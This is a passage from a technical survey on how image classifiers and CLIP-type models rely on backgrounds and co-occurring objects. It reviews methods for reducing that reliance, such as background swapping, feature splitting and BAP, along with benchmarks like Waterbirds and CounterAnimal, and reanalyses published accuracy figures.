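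Making a model invariant to the scene can discard information that is useful in every scene. A bird's posture might be an example, because it depends on both the species and whether there is water to swim in. A strictly invariant model could not use a duck's swimming posture, even though the posture is part of the duck. Veitch and colleagues ran their experiments on text, mainly product reviews. Models trained towards invariance performed better when the association changed, but were somewhat less accurate under the training conditions.

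### Is a marsh evidence for a heron?

Habitat shows how far the definitions can disagree. Herons feed in marshes, so a marsh in the background makes "heron" more likely.

| Definition of a spurious cue | Is the marsh spurious? |
|---|---|
| Not causal | No. If someone drains the marsh, the herons leave. |
| Not stable | It depends on the environments. The link may hold across one region's wetlands but fail in zoos and city parks. |
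| Not part of the object | Yes. |
| Not what the user intended | No for a birdwatcher who wants the most likely name. Yes for a researcher who is studying whether herons have moved into cities. |

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Bell and Wang note that its makers treat the background as irrelevant to telling waterbirds from landbirds. This assumption is useful for testing whether a model can ignore the background, but a model that fails the test might still be better at identifying birds in the wild.

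An outline of the object is enough to measure how much a model relies on context, but whether that reliance is a mistake depends mostly on how stable the contextual cue is and what the user wants the model to do.

### Using an unstable cue safely

Invariant models ignore unstable cues, but Eastwood and colleagues argue that this wastes information. If a model knew that the correlation was reversed in a new place, it could treat desert as evidence for cows and be right 90% of the time again. They show how a model can discover the reversal without labelled pictures from the new place.

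A simplified version for the cows and camels works as follows:

1. The program labels pictures from the new place by shape alone, which is still right 80% of the time.
2. It counts how often these rough labels are "cow" when the background is pasture. Suppose the answer is 26%.
3. It corrects for the errors in the labels. If the true share of cows is $p$, the program should find $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, so a count of 26% means that $p$ is 10%.
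4. It combines the corrected background evidence with the shape, using Bayes' rule as before.

The program has learned that pasture now favours camels by 9 to 1. If the backgrounds were uninformative, the program would have found 50% in step 2 and $p$ would also be 50%, so it would ignore the backgrounds.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the full method on artificial data in which the stable cue was right 75% of the time. The unstable cue was right 95% or 70% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored 9.9%, training for invariance 74.9% and their method 89.2%, close to the best possible score of 90%. The gains were much smaller on real images. Adapting to the new style added 2 to 3 percentage points on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and all the methods did about equally well on medical images.

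The method needs to start from a stable cue whose accuracy can be estimated reliably, and such a cue is hard to find in raw pixels. The proof also assumes that the two cues are independent given the class, though the method still scored 88.6% in an artificial test that broke this assumption.

The method also needs enough unlabelled pictures to detect that the correlation has changed. A new wildlife camera could supply them within weeks, so the method suits a site where animals and scenery go together in an unfamiliar way. It cannot help with a single exception, such as one cow on a beach among thousands in pastures, because one picture would hardly change the estimate. The model would still have to recognise that cow by its shape.

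## Can reliance on context be reduced, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce a model's reliance on context by changing its training pictures, its training objective, its internal representation, or the pictures it is given after training. To judge any of these methods, researchers need to know how much accuracy the model gains in unusual contexts and how much it loses in usual ones.

The gap between a model's accuracy on objects among usual and unusual neighbours is not enough to measure its reliance on context, because the gap can shrink when the model simply gets worse. Gairola and colleagues trained the detector Co-DINO with Mosaic, a common technique that stitches several photographs into one. This typicality gap fell from 9.2 to 6.4 points on COCO, but average precision also fell, from 53.2 to 46.1 for objects among usual neighbours and from 44.0 to 39.7 for objects among unusual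 ones.

### Changing the training pictures

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation between objects and backgrounds in the training set. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand pictures, in which each object has a background from a random class. It was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand test pictures than the same network trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next, where all objects of one class have backgrounds from the same wrong class.

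The retrained network did worse on ordinary photographs, by an estimated 11 points or more. It scored about 70.9% on Mixed-Rand, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that show the object, which include Mixed-Rand and the ordinary photographs. It therefore scored at most about 74.7% on ordinary photographs, compared with 86.0% for the ordinary network.

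Ignoring the background may explain only part of the loss in accuracy. The retrained network was trained only on cut-outs with rough edges on tiled scenery, so whole photographs differed from its training images.

Many newer methods use Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted birds that Sagawa and colleagues made in 2020, as a test. The model has to say whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. Most training pictures show the expected combination:

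| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95% of these pictures. To detect such a classifier, researchers calculate accuracy separately for each of the four groups and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy, which would be 0% in this case.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated the Mixed-Rand idea. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has three steps:

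1. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds. For Waterbirds, it learned from 287 pictures in which someone had marked the patches that contained the bird.
2. An inpainting network fills the holes left by the objects.
3. During training, a program pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background, after resizing, moving and rotating the object.

In another test, the 240 training pictures with unexpected backgrounds were removed, so that every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. Ordinary training then gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, compared with about 92.2% for AutoBackSwap. The quality of the inpainting mattered little, and even scrambled pixels often worked well.

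Waterbirds is a favourable test for AutoBackSwap because both the benchmark and the method put cut-out birds on new backgrounds. The training pictures therefore closely resemble the test pictures, which avoids much of the unfamiliarity that may have hurt the Mixed-Rand network on ordinary photographs.

### Pasting in unusual neighbours

The same approach can break correlations between objects. Existing methods paste extra objects into training photographs without considering what is already there. Gairola and colleagues instead favour objects that rarely appear with the largest object in the photograph, which they call the anchor. If the anchor is $a$, their rule, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, chooses category $j$ with probability

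$$P(j\mid a)\;\propto\;\exp\bigl(3.5\,A(a,j)\bigr),\qquad A(a,j)=\frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

$A$ is 1 for pairs of objects that never appear together in the COCO training images. If toaster and giraffe are such a pair, and toaster and microwave have an NPMI of 0.43, a photograph of a toaster is about 12 times as likely to receive a giraffe as it is to receive a microwave.

The researchers apply the rule in the last part of training. They also add some synthetic scenes with unusual combinations from STRANGE-Bench, then average the resulting network's weights with those of the network they started from. The table shows F1 scores for a DINOv3 network trained in four ways.

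| Training | COCO, usual neighbours | COCO, unusual | Synthetic, usual | Synthetic, unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 89.7 | 67.5 |
| Random pasting, real cut-outs | 78.8 | 75.1 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| Random pasting, real and generated cut-outs | 80.2 | 76.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| The same cut-outs, with the new rule | 80.6 | 76.8 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

Compared with standard training, the full method narrowed the typicality gap by 1.6 points on COCO and 23.0 points on the synthetic scenes. Random pasting alone narrowed it by 1.4 and 22.9 points. Over four training runs each, the average COCO gap was 4.2 points without the rule and 4.1 with it. The rule made more difference for Co-DINO. Adding it to random pasting of real cut-outs reduced that model's gap on the synthetic scenes from 3.9 to 2.1 points.

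The larger figure probably does not hold for real photographs. On Objects365 photographs, with unusual pairs defined by that dataset's own statistics, the DINOv3 gap was 7.9 points after standard training and 7.7 after the full method.

The extra training scenes came from the same image generator as the test scenes, but this can't explain most of the improvement on the synthetic test scenes, since pasting only real cut-outs reduced the gap from 22.2 to 4.3 points. The gains also held for categories absent from the generated training scenes and for test scenes from a smaller version of the generator.

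The content of the scenes may matter more. The STRANGE-Bench captions specify a minimalist scene with every object fully visible, so the main difficulty is the unusual combination of objects. Pasting doesn't necessarily help models recognize the small or half-hidden objects in real photographs.

Gairola and colleagues also tried removing neighbouring objects instead of adding them. They took COCO photographs that contained two categories, inpainted over the objects of one category, and trained DINOv3 to recognise the other. This evidently did little to help the network recognise objects beside unusual neighbours, as the synthetic gap narrowed only from 20.0 to 18.2 points and the COCO gap widened from 4.8 to 5.2. Overall F1 on COCO fell from 80.9 to 80.1.

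### Changing the training objective

Developers can also keep the photographs and change what the network learns from them. Singh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for their 20 most biased pairs, such as skis and person.

Their first method uses class activation maps, heatmaps of the image regions that support each category. In a photograph of a skier, the map for "skis" should cover the skis and the map for "person" should cover the person. The researchers multiply the two maps point by point and penalise the network for any overlap. The network could avoid this penalty by moving the maps to irrelevant parts of the picture, so a second penalty keeps them close to the maps of a normally trained network.

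The second method, feature splitting, divides the numbers entering the network's final layer into two random halves, $x_o$ and $x_s$. The scores for the categories are

$$\hat y = W_o^{\top}x_o + W_s^{\top}x_s$$

where $W_o$ and $W_s$ are the weights for each half. When a training picture shows skis without a person, the program replaces $x_s$ with its recent average and leaves $W_s$ unchanged. The network must then learn to recognise the skis through the first half. For all other pictures, and when the model is in use, both halves work normally, so the network can still use a skier as evidence.

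Training also gives more weight to pictures of skis alone. The weight is the square root of the number of ski pictures with the co-occurring object divided by the number without it, which is $\sqrt{2209/29}$, or about 8.7.

The table shows mean average precision for the 20 categories. The last two rows are simpler alternatives.

| Training | Object alone | With its usual companion |
|---|---|---|
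| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Separate activation maps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 |
| Tenfold weight for pictures of the object alone | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Discard pictures that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |

Feature splitting gained 4.3 points on objects shown alone and lost only 0.2 when the companion was present. It also lowered average precision for COCO's other 60 object categories by about 0.2 points. Extra weight by itself helped lone objects slightly more but lost 5.4 points when the companion was present. Discarding pictures containing both the object and its companion was much worse, because it removed most of the examples from which the network could learn what the object looks like.

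The activation maps may have done less well because the area around a companion often contains useful evidence. The penalty discourages the network from using that area even when the companion is there.

The researchers then tested the networks, without further training, on UnRel, the collection of real photographs of unusual combinations. Average precision was 42.0 with standard training, 45.3 with separate activation maps and 52.1 with feature splitting. These gains are encouraging because the photographs came from another source, but only three of the 20 biased categories were available.

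### Changing the representation

CLIP-type models turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other programs can use for many tasks. Removing the background's influence from the embedding could therefore help all of those tasks at once. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, start from the observation that these embeddings are roughly additive:

$$z \approx v_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{background}}$$

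The embedding of a cow on a beach resembles the sum of the embeddings of the cow and the beach. A test on 300,000 composite pictures measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Among vision transformers of the same size, the average similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for the self-supervised DINOv2. Some of this similarity may have little to do with additivity, because these models' embeddings of natural images all point in broadly similar directions.

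Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP) first pastes the same object onto many random backgrounds and averages the embeddings. The object's contribution stays in the average, while the backgrounds blend into something nearly the same for every object. BAP then trains the model to give the object an embedding close to this average on any new background.

To test the result on Waterbirds, the researchers froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings, once with the usual background in 95% of training pictures and once with it in all of them. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

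| CLIP model | Usual background in 95% | In 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.6% (79.8%) | 24.5% (62.4%) |
| Trained on the same composites with class labels | 82.7% (91.1%) | 71.4% (86.7%) |
| BAP | 92.1% (94.3%) | 91.8% (94.2%) |

When every training bird had its usual background (the 100% test), SigLIP2 reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.7%. Zaazou and Thomas believe theirs was the first method to exceed 90% in this test.

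That condition applies only to the final classifier. The CLIP model underneath had already trained on birds from one photograph collection pasted onto random scenes from another, the same two collections Sagawa and colleagues used to make Waterbirds. BAP therefore learns to separate birds from backgrounds with the help of additional pictures in which the two don't always match.

The middle row of the table shows that training on these composites is not enough by itself. The model in that row saw the same composites and also learned from the correct labels, but scored 20 points lower than BAP in the 100% test. But when the task was classifying people by gender in stereotyped settings, the comparison model based on SigLIP2 scored slightly higher than BAP with 95% correlation (76.2% versus 75.8%), though much lower with 100%.

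A network can learn to ignore backgrounds in composites without learning much that is useful for other pictures. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the targets with two arbitrary lists of numbers, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on synthetic pictures like those used in training, but fell as low as 11.7% on real-world tests.

With its proper targets, BAP helped on real photographs. In one test, all the training cars were on grass and all the training trucks were on water. BAP's worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than the unmodified CLIP model's, even though BAP's composites included no trucks.

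Reducing reliance on context makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds. This may be acceptable for a bird classifier, but it would be a serious defect in a program that describes scenes or searches for pictures of beaches.

### Removing the background before classification

A program can also cut the object out of the picture when the model is in use. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called OCCAM, which divides the picture into regions, places each on plain grey and enlarges it. It then chooses the region most likely to contain the main object and classifies only that region. OCCAM uses existing models and needs no further training.

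Removing the background worked better when the masks outlined objects more accurately. On ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures with unusual backgrounds, a SigLIP model scored 78.5% with masks from a strong segmentation program and 71.5% with cruder masks. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, scored 73.3% without masks. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that poor masks can cancel the benefit of removing the background.

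Choosing the right region is harder than outlining it. If the program selects the lawn instead of the dog, the classifier receives only the lawn and has less information than it would from the whole photograph. Rubinstein and colleagues describe this choice as an unsolved problem and present their high scores as what the method could achieve if a program could choose the right region reliably.

The region can be chosen in two ways. One relies on how certain several classifiers are about each region. The other picks the region that gives the correct label the highest probability, which is useful for studying the masks but impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct label. It can also make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier guesses at random between two labels for each of five regions in an image. At least one guess would be right about 97% of the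 time, and this method would pick it. Near-perfect scores from this method on a two-class test such as Waterbirds would therefore be weak evidence of practical accuracy.

Even a perfect mask can remove helpful context when it cuts out the background: a CLIP model mistook a cropped car for a plug. OCCAM can reduce this risk by giving the whole picture and a mask marking the object to a model that accepts both, so the background remains available.

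An even simpler method is to tell the model to ignore the background. Roder and Schweighofer did this with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 70.6%. Without a score for the same model under an ordinary prompt, it is unclear whether the instruction helped.

### Which methods need background labels?

Some methods require a background label for each training picture. Group DRO uses these labels to concentrate training on the group with the highest error. DFR trains a network normally, then retrains its last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group. Instead of using the labels, AFR gives more weight to pictures that an ordinary model classifies poorly.

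Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods with their own and with an earlier method by Chang and colleagues, which trains on pictures with either the object or the background replaced. The figures are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, with and without the 240 unexpected pictures in training.

| Method | Labels needed besides the class | With exceptions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
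| Group DRO | Background type | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | Background type, for the balanced set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AFR | None | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Chang and colleagues | Outlines of all objects | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | Object patches in 287 pictures | over 92.7% | about 92.2% |

Background labels are of little use when every object in the training images appears on its usual background. If every waterbird is on water, for example, reweighting the images cannot give the network an example of a waterbird on land. The two methods that create new combinations of objects and backgrounds kept most of their accuracy.

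Information about where the object is can replace background labels, and it doesn't always have to be precise. With BAP, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with exact outlines, 90.5% with outlines that cut off parts of the bird, and 82.5% with boxes. Using 50 outlined objects came within 3 points of the result with about 5,000, as long as each of the 50 appeared on at least 16 backgrounds.

The methods for co-occurring objects need different information. Feature splitting requires labels for both objects, as well as at least some pictures of one without the other. Pasting in unusual neighbours requires a collection of cut-outs and counts of how often categories appear together.

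All these methods also require someone to suspect which cue the model is relying on. Swapping backgrounds cannot remove a shortcut that is part of the object, a limit Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge for BAP.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

A model that ignores context completely will inevitably perform worse, because some objects can't be identified from their own pixels. Reducing reliance on context without eliminating it can reduce performance much less. Training on Mixed-Rand left a network almost unable to classify backgrounds and lowered its performance on ordinary photographs by at least 11 points, while feature splitting lowered performance by 0.2 points when the usual co-occurring object was present.

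Some methods improve recognition of objects among both usual and unusual neighbours. When Gairola and colleagues trained Co-DINO with pasted real objects and their sampling rule, average precision on COCO rose from 53.2 to 54.0 among usual neighbours and from 44.0 to 45.5 among unusual ones. This is possible because standard training doesn't extract all the information in the object's pixels, so a better method can improve recognition in both settings. The gain may not come from the sampling rule, since the full method also added generated scenes and averaged two networks.

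The trade-off also depends on how much of the network is trained. With DINOv3 frozen and only a final layer trained, randomly pasting real and generated cut-outs raised F1 from 63.2 to 64.4 for objects among unusual neighbours but lowered it from 71.8 to 70.3 for objects among usual ones. When the whole network was trained, the same pasting improved both scores. A final layer can only reweight the features it receives. If those features already mix information about an object with information about the objects that usually appear with it, giving less weight to the context also discards information about the object.

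Waterbirds results cannot show how much accuracy models lose in ordinary use when they rely less on context. Zaazou and Thomas tested equal numbers of birds from all four groups, so half the test pictures had unexpected backgrounds, compared with 5% in the original training set. Average accuracy on such a test can rise even if the model gets worse on birds in their usual surroundings. Weighting the groups by their frequency in training would reveal that loss, but Roder and Schweighofer chose not to because the groups in their training and test sets often differ.

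## Do newer and larger models rely on context less?

Special training methods can reduce reliance on context, and ordinary progress may too, since newer models have better designs, more parameters and far more training images. Their accuracy usually drops by fewer percentage points when the context is misleading, but much of that improvement comes from making fewer mistakes of every kind.

### The trend in 2020

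Xiao and colleagues compared the ImageNet accuracy of networks trained on the full dataset with their accuracy on each version of ImageNet-9. Networks that did better on ImageNet were generally more accurate on every version, including those showing only a background. They also tended to have a smaller gap in accuracy between images with fitting backgrounds and images with random ones. Xiao and colleagues concluded that better networks can get more information from backgrounds and are also less easily misled by them.

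The two findings are compatible because a network can learn more about which backgrounds go with which objects and still rely little on the background when the object is clear. The table shows the five pretrained networks.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on backgrounds alone | Background gap (points) | Odds of a mistake multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 15.7% | 13.6 | 1.8 |
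| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 11.9% | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 17.8% | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | 78.5% | 20.7% | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| DPN-92 | 80.0% | 20.6% | 7.8 | 1.7 |

The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, adjusts for how few points a model can lose when it makes few mistakes. It uses the odds of a mistake, which are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. If an unusual background raises one model's error rate from 20% to 33.3% and another's from 4% to 7.7%, the first loses 13 percentage points of accuracy and the second less than 4, but the odds of a mistake double for both.

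The gap fell from 13.6 points for MobileNet-v3 to 7.8 for DPN-92, but random backgrounds multiplied the odds of a mistake by about the same amount for both. Most of the drop therefore reflects DPN-92's higher general accuracy. The smaller gap is a real improvement for a user who cares only about the number of mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that DPN-92 relies less on the background.

Five networks are also too few to establish a trend. MobileNet-v3 has the lowest accuracy and the largest gap, and without it the relationship is weak. ResNet-50 has the smallest gap, although two others are more accurate.

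### Convolutional networks and transformers

All the networks in that comparison were convolutional. Early tests of transformers gave mixed results. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) compared a vision transformer with BiT, a family of large convolutional networks, on ImageNet-9. The transformer did better than BiT but worse than the older ResNet-50. The paper suggests that cutting the picture into patches may make it harder for the transformer to process small local structures.

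Moayeri's study of noise on objects and backgrounds, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, also tested models on pictures with the background greyed out. Transformers did well, while accuracy fell most for SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, and for ResNets trained to resist small pixel changes. When the researchers fitted a new final layer to each model's features for these pictures, only transformer features gave high accuracy. Transformers may therefore keep information about the object more separate from information about the background, even though they use both. But greying out the background tests how well a model copes without scenery, not how well it resists misleading scenery.

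In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) tested 13 models on abstract and real backgrounds. They used existing outlines to cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto the new backgrounds. The abstract backgrounds were white, black or random noise, and the real ones were photographs of scenes and textures. The dataset has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones.

Some objects make better cut-outs than others, so the researchers rated each class's cut-outs for detail, size, cropping and distinctiveness, on a five-level scale from "bad" to "very good". The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models on the classes rated "very good". The last column, again calculated from the accuracies, compares real backgrounds with the original pictures.

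| Model | Type | Original | Abstract background | Real background | Odds of a mistake multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | 61.5% | 47.1% | 39.1% | 2.5 |
| MobileNet V3 | Convolutional | 79.5% | 71.3% | 60.5% | 2.5 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 84.4% | 78.3% | 75.2% | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 1.5 |
| ViT-L | Transformer | 85.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 2.2 |
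| SwinV2-B | Transformer | 86.3% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 1.7 |
| MaxViT-T | Mixture of both | 87.5% | 84.1% | 80.9% | 1.7 |

AlexNet, from 2012, lost 22.4 points on real backgrounds, while ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with a more modern design, lost 4.9. The improvement is smaller when measured in odds. Whether a model is convolutional or a transformer makes no consistent difference. ConvNeXt-L did best, and the transformer ViT-L did worse on real backgrounds than the convolutional ResNet-152, despite being slightly more accurate on the original pictures. These models also differ in size and training method, so the table cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

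ConvNeXt-L's advantage over ResNet-152 comes mainly from handling objects better when they are pasted onto any new background. On abstract backgrounds, it lost about 1.5 points, compared with about 6 for ResNet-152. Both networks lost about 3 more points when real scenery replaced the abstract backgrounds. If that second loss measures the effect of misleading scenery, the two networks are about equally affected.

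ImageNet-BG has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so each model's drop in accuracy includes the effect of pasting. The drop also depends on the quality of the cut-outs. ConvNeXt-L lost 4.9 points on the classes with the best-rated cut-outs but 9.5 on all classes, and the 6.4% that Piekarek and Szyc give as their main result lies between the two.

Some classes depended on their surroundings much more than average. Across the 13 models, mean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 19.2% for volleyballs on real backgrounds and from 98.4% to 10.2% for maypoles, though the maypole cut-outs were rated only "questionable". Other classes became easier. For selected models, accuracy on typewriter keyboards rose from 54.2% to 74.3%, perhaps because the original pictures contained other objects that the models named instead.

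ResNet-152, ConvNeXt-L and MaxViT-T had many of their largest losses on the same classes. Piekarek and Szyc take this as evidence that the training data matter more than the architecture. That is plausible, but all three models also received the same cut-outs, and a poor cut-out would hurt any of them.

### Animals on easy and hard backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, the dataset that Agarwal and colleagues later criticised, to study the effects of model size and training data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, they describe selecting its unedited photographs as follows.

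1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife photographs, for animals among the ImageNet classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs with wrong labels, more than one kind of animal, or an animal that was largely hidden or too small in the frame.
3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph as water, snow, grass, sky or one of several other types.
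4. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group.

The resulting dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

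The two groups are based on the model's accuracy, not on how common the backgrounds are, although the dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls them "common" and "counter". To check whether the easy backgrounds are also the more common ones, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and counted the backgrounds among the 100 best matches for each animal. Of the 44 animals in their table, 36 appeared more often on the easy background, seven more often on the hard one, and one equally often on both. Many of the counts are very small, and the pairs of backgrounds do not always match those in the dataset. For vultures, the sky is the easy background in the dataset but the hard one in the count.

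Two of the seven exceptions are the Arctic fox and the ptarmigan, a kind of grouse. For both, snow is the easy background and grass the hard one, although grass is slightly more common in the count. Both animals are white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so photographs on grass often show them in a different colour. A model could fail on those photographs because of the colour, without using the background.

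### Larger models and cleaner data

All the CLIP models did worse on the hard photographs. The table shows how their accuracy varied with model size and training data. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are collections of captioned pictures strictly filtered for quality. LAION-2B is larger than DataComp-1B but less strictly filtered. OpenAI has not released its training pictures.

| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Odds of a mistake multiplied by |
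|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
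| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and cleaner data reduce reliance on backgrounds, while adding more pictures does little. Increasing the LAION training data from 400 million to 2 billion pictures reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14.

The drops in points support the claims that model size and data quality reduce reliance on context, but the odds give much weaker support. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the largest halved the drop but reduced the effect on the odds only from 2.4 to 2.1. Of OpenAI's models, the larger one showed a greater effect on the odds. Wang and colleagues also adjusted for general accuracy, by comparing each model's score on hard photographs with the typical score of models that do equally well on easy ones. They report that size and data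 quality still helped. Both therefore seem likely to have some effect, but a smaller one than the raw drops suggest.

When Gairola and colleagues tested models on objects with unusual neighbours, larger networks also had narrower gaps, but models trained on more images did not. Neither study gives reason to expect that more training images alone will solve the problem.

### Did the choice of photographs make CLIP look worse?

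Networks trained on ImageNet generally had smaller drops than comparable CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues describe them as more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal. But they used a CLIP model's mistakes to choose which photographs counted as hard, which tends to make CLIP models look worse than others.

Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP model, and called the new set CounterAnimal-I. The table shows how many points each model drops on each of the two sets.

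| Model | Set chosen with CLIP | Set chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose the first set) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 (chose the second set) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The objection is largely correct. Each model used to select a set dropped over 10 points more on that set than on the other. The selection also affected related models. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 did better than both CLIP versions on the first set but slightly worse than both on the second. CounterAnimal therefore cannot show that ImageNet training makes models more robust in general.

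Wang and colleagues instead interpret the reversal as evidence that the two families have learned different correlations. The selected backgrounds support this interpretation, since the hard background for box turtles is bare earth in one set and water in the other. Chance errors by one network also can't fully explain the selection effect, because it extends to models that were not used to select the photographs.

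The same reasoning applies to older tests on which CLIP models did much better than ImageNet models, because researchers had designed many of those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues add that some CLIP training collections contain pictures from earlier robustness tests. A model may therefore score well because it has already seen such pictures, not because it has learned to ignore their backgrounds. The same doubt applies to the high ObjectNet scores of recent models.

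### Does learning from captions help?

A caption can mention the background as well as the object, so captions might teach a model to distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues tested this with ColoredCOCO, which places nine kinds of COCO object on coloured backgrounds. Each kind of object had its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, but the colours no longer matched the objects in the test.

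They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models on these pictures. They used captions that named only the object for one version, captions that also named the background colour for another, and class labels for a third. The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/16.

| Further training | Colours as in training | Colours changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Captions naming the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
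| Captions naming the object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| Class labels | 94.8% | 1.3% |

The unmodified model hardly relied on the colours, but after each of the three kinds of further training it used them instead of the objects. Naming the colour in the caption did not prevent this. A ResNet-50 version of CLIP did slightly worse when trained with captions than with labels. The result suggests that the training pictures matter more than whether the model learns from captions or labels.

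Wang and colleagues also prove a related result for a simplified model with one feature for the object and one for the background. If the background is a strong and consistent cue that nearly always agrees with the caption in training, CLIP's training method makes the model rely on the background and fail when it doesn't match the caption. ColoredCOCO is similarly extreme, since plain colours are much easier to recognise than most real scenery.

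Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unwanted cues in CLIP models that they had not retrained. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a picture's embedding as a sum of a few components from a large learned collection. Here, the collection had 30,000 components, of which 64 could be active at once. A component might respond to dogs, clip art or a red tint. The researchers estimated how much each one contributes to the match between a picture and a class name:

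$$R_j = y - y_{(a_j=0)} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $y$ is the match, $a_j$ is the strength of component $j$, and $y_{(a_j=0)}$ is the match with that component removed. The researchers calculated each component's average contribution for real pictures of the class, then looked for other pictures that matched the class name strongly because a component contributed far more than usual. They flagged contributions more than three standard deviations above the average and inspected the results by hand. For example, if a component contributes 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, a contribution of 0.04 is four standard deviations above the average and would be flagged.

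They found more than 220 failures. Some came from misleading surroundings or other visual cues, but others came from ambiguous words ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", or text in the picture. They then tested how well four sizes of CLIP, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, could tell true pictures of a class from these misleading ones. Larger models consistently did better, but they were also better at telling true pictures from unrelated ones, so part of the improvement again reflects greater general ability.

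Training a classifier on CLIP embeddings can bring back a shortcut that matching by class name would be less likely to use, since matching by name was more robust to misleading visual cues in this study. In a skin cancer example from Dreyer and colleagues, a trained classifier had learned to treat a red tint in the background as a sign that a mole was harmless. Adding red to the pictures lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. Varying that component at random during training reduced the drop in accuracy from about 21 points to about 5.

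### Missed and invented objects

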